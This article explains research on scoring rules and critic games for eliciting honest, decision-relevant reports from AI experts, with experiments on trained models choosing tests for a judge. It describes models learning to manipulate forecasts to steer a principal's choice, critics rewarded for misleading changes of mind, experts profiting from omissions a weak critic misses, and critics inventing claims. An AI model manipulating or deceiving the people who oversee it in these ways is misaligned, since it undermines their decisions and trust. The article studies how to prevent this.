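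Hudson objects to shares partly because people find it hard to write down everything they value. He also notes that an outcome can change what the principal wants, or how honestly the principal can report it. For instance, if the expert's pay depends on the principal's later satisfaction, the expert can earn more by recommending a plan that makes the principal easier to satisfy.

### Two experts who compete on accuracy

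Hudson's own solution needs no measure of benefit. The principal puts the same question to two experts, and each earns its own score minus the other's:

$$S_1 = s(p_1) - s(p_2), \qquad S_2 = s(p_2) - s(p_1)$$

Here s is a strictly proper rule, such as squared error, applied to the plan that the principal tries. If the experts steer the principal from A to B, each expert's penalty falls from 0.24 to 0.09. The difference between the two penalties is still zero, so neither expert gains from the easier plan.

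The principal also needs a suitable way to choose. In Hudson's main version, the principal chooses optimistically, using the more favourable of the two forecasts for each plan and picking the plan that looks best. If both experts say that A has a 5% chance, either can switch to 60%, get A tried and beat the other by 0.55², or about 0.30. If one expert exaggerates B's chance to 90%, the principal tries B, and an honest rival wins by 0.8², or 0.64.

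Hudson proves that whenever neither expert can gain by changing only its own report (an equilibrium), the principal chooses the best plan and both experts forecast it honestly. He also proves that among symmetric rules, only this kind of zero-sum scoring can work, so a developer is unlikely to get the incentives right by accident. The experts still have only a weak reason to be honest about plans that the principal doesn't try.

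An optimistic principal goes by the more favorable of two experts' forecasts, so one expert's objection, true or false, can't stop a plan that the other expects to succeed. If the objection is true, the bad plan goes ahead and the overconfident expert loses points afterwards. This never happens in equilibrium, because no expert would be overconfident, but it could happen often during training. Hudson concedes that a principal may not want to ignore half of the advice, and shows that with two experts, averaging their forecasts also works for principals with standard preferences.

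He tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. During training, the model could adjust its forecasts to influence the principal's decision, which made manipulation easy to learn. With ordinary scoring, accuracy rose for the chosen actions, but accuracy over all actions rose and then fell sharply, and the principal's benefit stopped improving early. With competing forecasts, accuracy over all actions and the principal's benefit both kept rising. Competition also removed manipulation that a model had already learned. When the two forecasts differed slightly, competition removed it faster and more completely than training in which the forecast could no longer affect the decision.

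### Paying for a changed mind

All these rules assume that the principal has asked about the right outcomes. A manager who asks only for the chance of success, for example, won't learn whether a failure would be small or disastrous. Someone has to point out what the question leaves out, and a natural way to encourage that is to pay anyone whose information changes the decision.

In a 2014 blog post, *How to buy a truth from a liar*, Katja Grace proposed paying people for changing the principal's mind and suggested that repeating the procedure would lead to the truth. Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) applied a similar idea to training AI. One model forecasts what a person will believe about a question at the end of a discussion, and a second model is rewarded for arguments that move this forecast. Once no argument moves it, the forecast accounts for everything the second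 model could have said, and developers can use it without holding the discussion. But the forecast is of the person's opinion, so if a false argument would convince the person for good, an accurate forecast includes the mistake.

There is also a limit on combining such payments with payment for results. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that when experts could hold any private information, a proper rule can't pay more for information just because it changes the decision. A critic who recommends switching to a plan with a 60% chance of success must earn the same on average as one who recommends keeping a current plan with a 60% chance. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest paying experts in advance according to how useful their information is likely to be.

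*Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) avoids this limit by paying experts for the change in the decision, whatever happens afterwards, and by assuming that they all have the same information.

### A software decision

Their example is a manager who has to keep an old software system or deploy a new one. The experts know these probabilities:

| Outcome | Value to the manager | Old system | New system |
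|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds target | 10 | 5% | 45% |
| Meets target | 9 | 65% | 30% |
| Minor failure | 5 | 25% | 5% |
| Major failure | 0 | 5% | 20% |

A report can merge outcomes so the manager has less to attend to. The manager then treats the merged outcomes as equally likely and keeps the old system if there is a tie.

| What the manager sees | Expected value, old | Expected value, new | Choice |
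|---|---|---|---|
| All four outcomes | 7.60 | 7.45 | Old |
| Success, minor failure, major failure | 7.90 | 7.38 | Old |
| Success, failure | 7.40 | 7.75 | New |
| A single outcome | 6.00 | 6.00 | Old |

Merging the two kinds of success does no harm. Merging the two kinds of failure as well leads the manager to deploy the wrong system, even though every number in the report is correct. The manager values any "failure" at 2.5, but most of the new system's failures are major and most of the old system's are minor.

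No payment rule can reliably get the right report from a single expert. If the new system's 75% chance of success consisted entirely of "exceeds target", the system would be worth 7.75, and the manager should deploy it. But the report with three outcomes would be the same as before, so the manager would still keep the old system. Nobody would then run the new system, so no later result would reveal the omission.

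Sometimes no detail would change the decision, so the best report merges everything. Every rule must therefore give that report the top score, and an expert can then submit it every time.

### The second opinion

Hudson and colleagues' remedy is to let a second expert, in the role of critic, split the outcomes further. Let S₁ and S₂ be the simplicity of the first and second reports, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first expert earns

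$$2S_1 - S_2 - 4c$$

where c is 1 if the second report changes the manager's decision and 0 if it doesn't. The second expert earns the negative of that amount.

To put numbers on this, let the simplicity of a report with n outcomes be 1 − n/4. The second expert's best replies are then:

| First report | Second expert's best reply | Decision | First expert's pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single outcome | Split it into success and failure | Old → new | −3.00 |
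| Success, failure | Split failure into minor and major | New → old | −3.25 |
| Success, minor failure, major failure | Repeat the report | Old | 0.25 |
| All four outcomes | Repeat the report | Old | 0 |

The first expert does best by reporting three outcomes, the shortest report that leads to a decision no further detail can change. If the second expert splits "success" into finer outcomes anyway, the decision stays the same and the second expert's loss grows from 0.25 to 0.50. The critic therefore loses money by nitpicking under this payment rule, whereas nothing in CriticGPT's reward specifically discouraged nitpicking.

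The first row shows a weakness of this payment rule, which rewards the second expert for changing the manager's mind even if the new decision is worse. With a single outcome, the manager correctly keeps the old system. The second expert then earns 3 points for a split that leads to the wrong decision.

A rebuttal fixes this by letting the first expert reply with a further split. If the reply restores the original decision, the first expert receives a bonus instead of a penalty. For example, after the misleading split into success and failure, the first expert separates minor from major failures, and the manager goes back to the old system. The second expert can foresee this and says nothing. The first expert still receives a heavy penalty for an omission that leads to a wrong decision, because no reply can restore that decision.

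When a rebuttal is available, the first expert in this example earns the most by reporting the single outcome. The tie-breaking rule happens to favour the right system, so the manager chooses correctly but learns nothing about either system. Rebuttals therefore suit a manager who wants only the decision, but the plain second opinion is better for one who also wants to see the facts that could change it.

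### Choosing tests for a judge

Hudson and colleagues tried the rules on pairs of programs that attempt the same task. An expert model chooses tests to run on both programs, and a judge uses the results to decide which is better. Adding a test corresponds to splitting an outcome, because it separates programs that previously looked alike.

The first experiment used prompts only. Both programs in each pair had bugs, but one was better. Claude Opus 5 chose the tests, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged which program was better from the results, without seeing the programs. When the prompt simply asked for tests, Opus supplied nearly 14 tests on average. The most insistent requests for brevity cut this to just under two, but the judge then made worse decisions. Prompts that described the second-opinion or rebuttal game led to fewer tests and better decisions than the other prompts. With one rebuttal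 prompt, Opus gave an average of 2.5 tests, and the judge chose correctly 86% of the time.

That is a useful result about prompting, but it can't show whether the payments work, because the researchers ran only the first turn of the game. No second expert challenged the tests, and nobody received a reward.

The second experiment used the second-opinion reward to train eight open models. Each model played all the roles in turn. It read the previous set of tests and kept it, added to it or replaced it. The judge was a copy of the same model with its reasoning switched off, and this time the judge could read the programs. The table shows results on new problems, with accuracy measured on pairs where one program was clearly better.

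| Model | Tests per report, before → after | Judge's correct choices, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.2, 3B | 3.98 → 4.98 | 85.6% → 77.7% |
| Granite 4.2, 8B | 5.16 → 2.48 | 94.8% → 88.6% |
| Granite 4.2, 30B | 4.02 → 3.32 | 91.7% → 90.7% |
| Nemotron 3, 30B | 4.08 → 1.80 | 94.0% → 85.3% |
| Nemotron 3, 120B | 3.39 → 3.58 | 93.1% → 94.6% |
| Nemotron 3, 550B | 3.23 → 3.07 | 95.4% → 93.6% |
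| Qwen 3.6, 35B | 4.12 → 2.26 | 94.0% → 89.9% |
| Qwen 3.8, 27B | 3.47 → 2.63 | 94.5% → 92.6% |

Six of the eight models learned to give fewer tests. Accuracy fell for seven of the eight, though only the 30-billion-parameter Nemotron's fall was statistically significant, and Hudson and colleagues describe accuracy as close to flat. The three models that cut the most tests lost between 4 and 9 points. The shorter reports probably left out something the judge needed.

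Two details make the accuracy figures harder to interpret. Before training, about 94% of replies from the smallest Nemotron and the 35-billion-parameter Qwen were in an invalid format, so their starting accuracy was measured on the few valid replies. The researchers also excluded some comparisons where the model moved the judge away from the correct choice, because the reward is meant to encourage such changes when the previous tests were inadequate. Including these comparisons would have lowered accuracy.

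### When the assumptions fail

The theorems describe experts who always find their most profitable move. A trained model may not, and if the second expert misses an omission, the first can profit from it. Hudson and colleagues measured this in a simpler experiment, where a model showed a judge as few pixels of a handwritten digit as possible. It learned to show about 35 pixels, and the judge named the digit correctly 98.6% of the time.

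In equilibrium, adding pixels should not have changed the judge's decision. The researchers added up to 32 pixels to each image, chosen to be the most damaging, and found that only 41% of the decisions both stayed the same and matched the judge's decision on the whole image. So the model usually gave the judge enough information to decide correctly, but not enough to prevent a good critic from changing the decision.

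That share rose to 91% when training sampled eight replies instead of four, based the penalty on the most damaging one, and counted smaller shifts in the judge's opinion as changes. The model then revealed more than twice as many pixels. When it had to choose pixels for two digits at once, the strictest version of this training failed to produce short reports. Getting closer to equilibrium therefore takes more computation and loses some of the brevity the method is meant to produce.

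Both of Hudson's schemes also assume that the experts have the same beliefs. If they don't, competition on accuracy can reward manipulation again, because an expert earns more when the principal tries the plan its rival is most wrong about. Suppose one expert knows that plan A has a 60% chance of success and plan B 10%, while the other believes the chances are 50% and 55%. If both report honestly, an optimistic principal tries A, and the better-informed expert wins by only 0.01. If that expert instead reports 50% for A, the principal tries B, and the expert wins by 0.45², or about 0.20.

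The experiments use one model for both experts because this largely removes the incentive. But if neither copy of the model knows that the new software can lose customer data, neither can point it out, and the first expert keeps its full reward for a short report. A human principal may also know things that neither copy does.

The restriction on what the experts can say may matter most. They can split outcomes, reveal pixels or choose tests, but they can't make up a result. DeepMind's critic could invent quotations, and a trained critic that writes free text could do the same. If the second expert could assert that the new system has a 60% risk of major failure, it would earn its 4 points as soon as the manager believed the claim.

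Even tests leave some room for deception, because the expected answer in each one can be wrong. The prompt in the first experiment therefore told the judge to check every expected answer against the task. A restricted report can also be true but hard to use. In the software example, a report that merges "exceeds target" with "major failure" has three outcomes, and no further detail would overturn the decision it leads to. If simplicity is measured only by the number of outcomes, the first expert earns as much for that strange report as for the sensible one.

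Hudson and colleagues have a version for experts who supply the probabilities themselves. The second expert can challenge either the forecast or the choice of outcomes. The experts also compete on accuracy once the result is known, with stakes high enough that an expert who lies about the chosen option loses more than they could gain by changing the decision. This protects against false probabilities for outcomes that the principal can later observe, but not against false explanations of the probabilities. The researchers have not yet tested it on a trained model.
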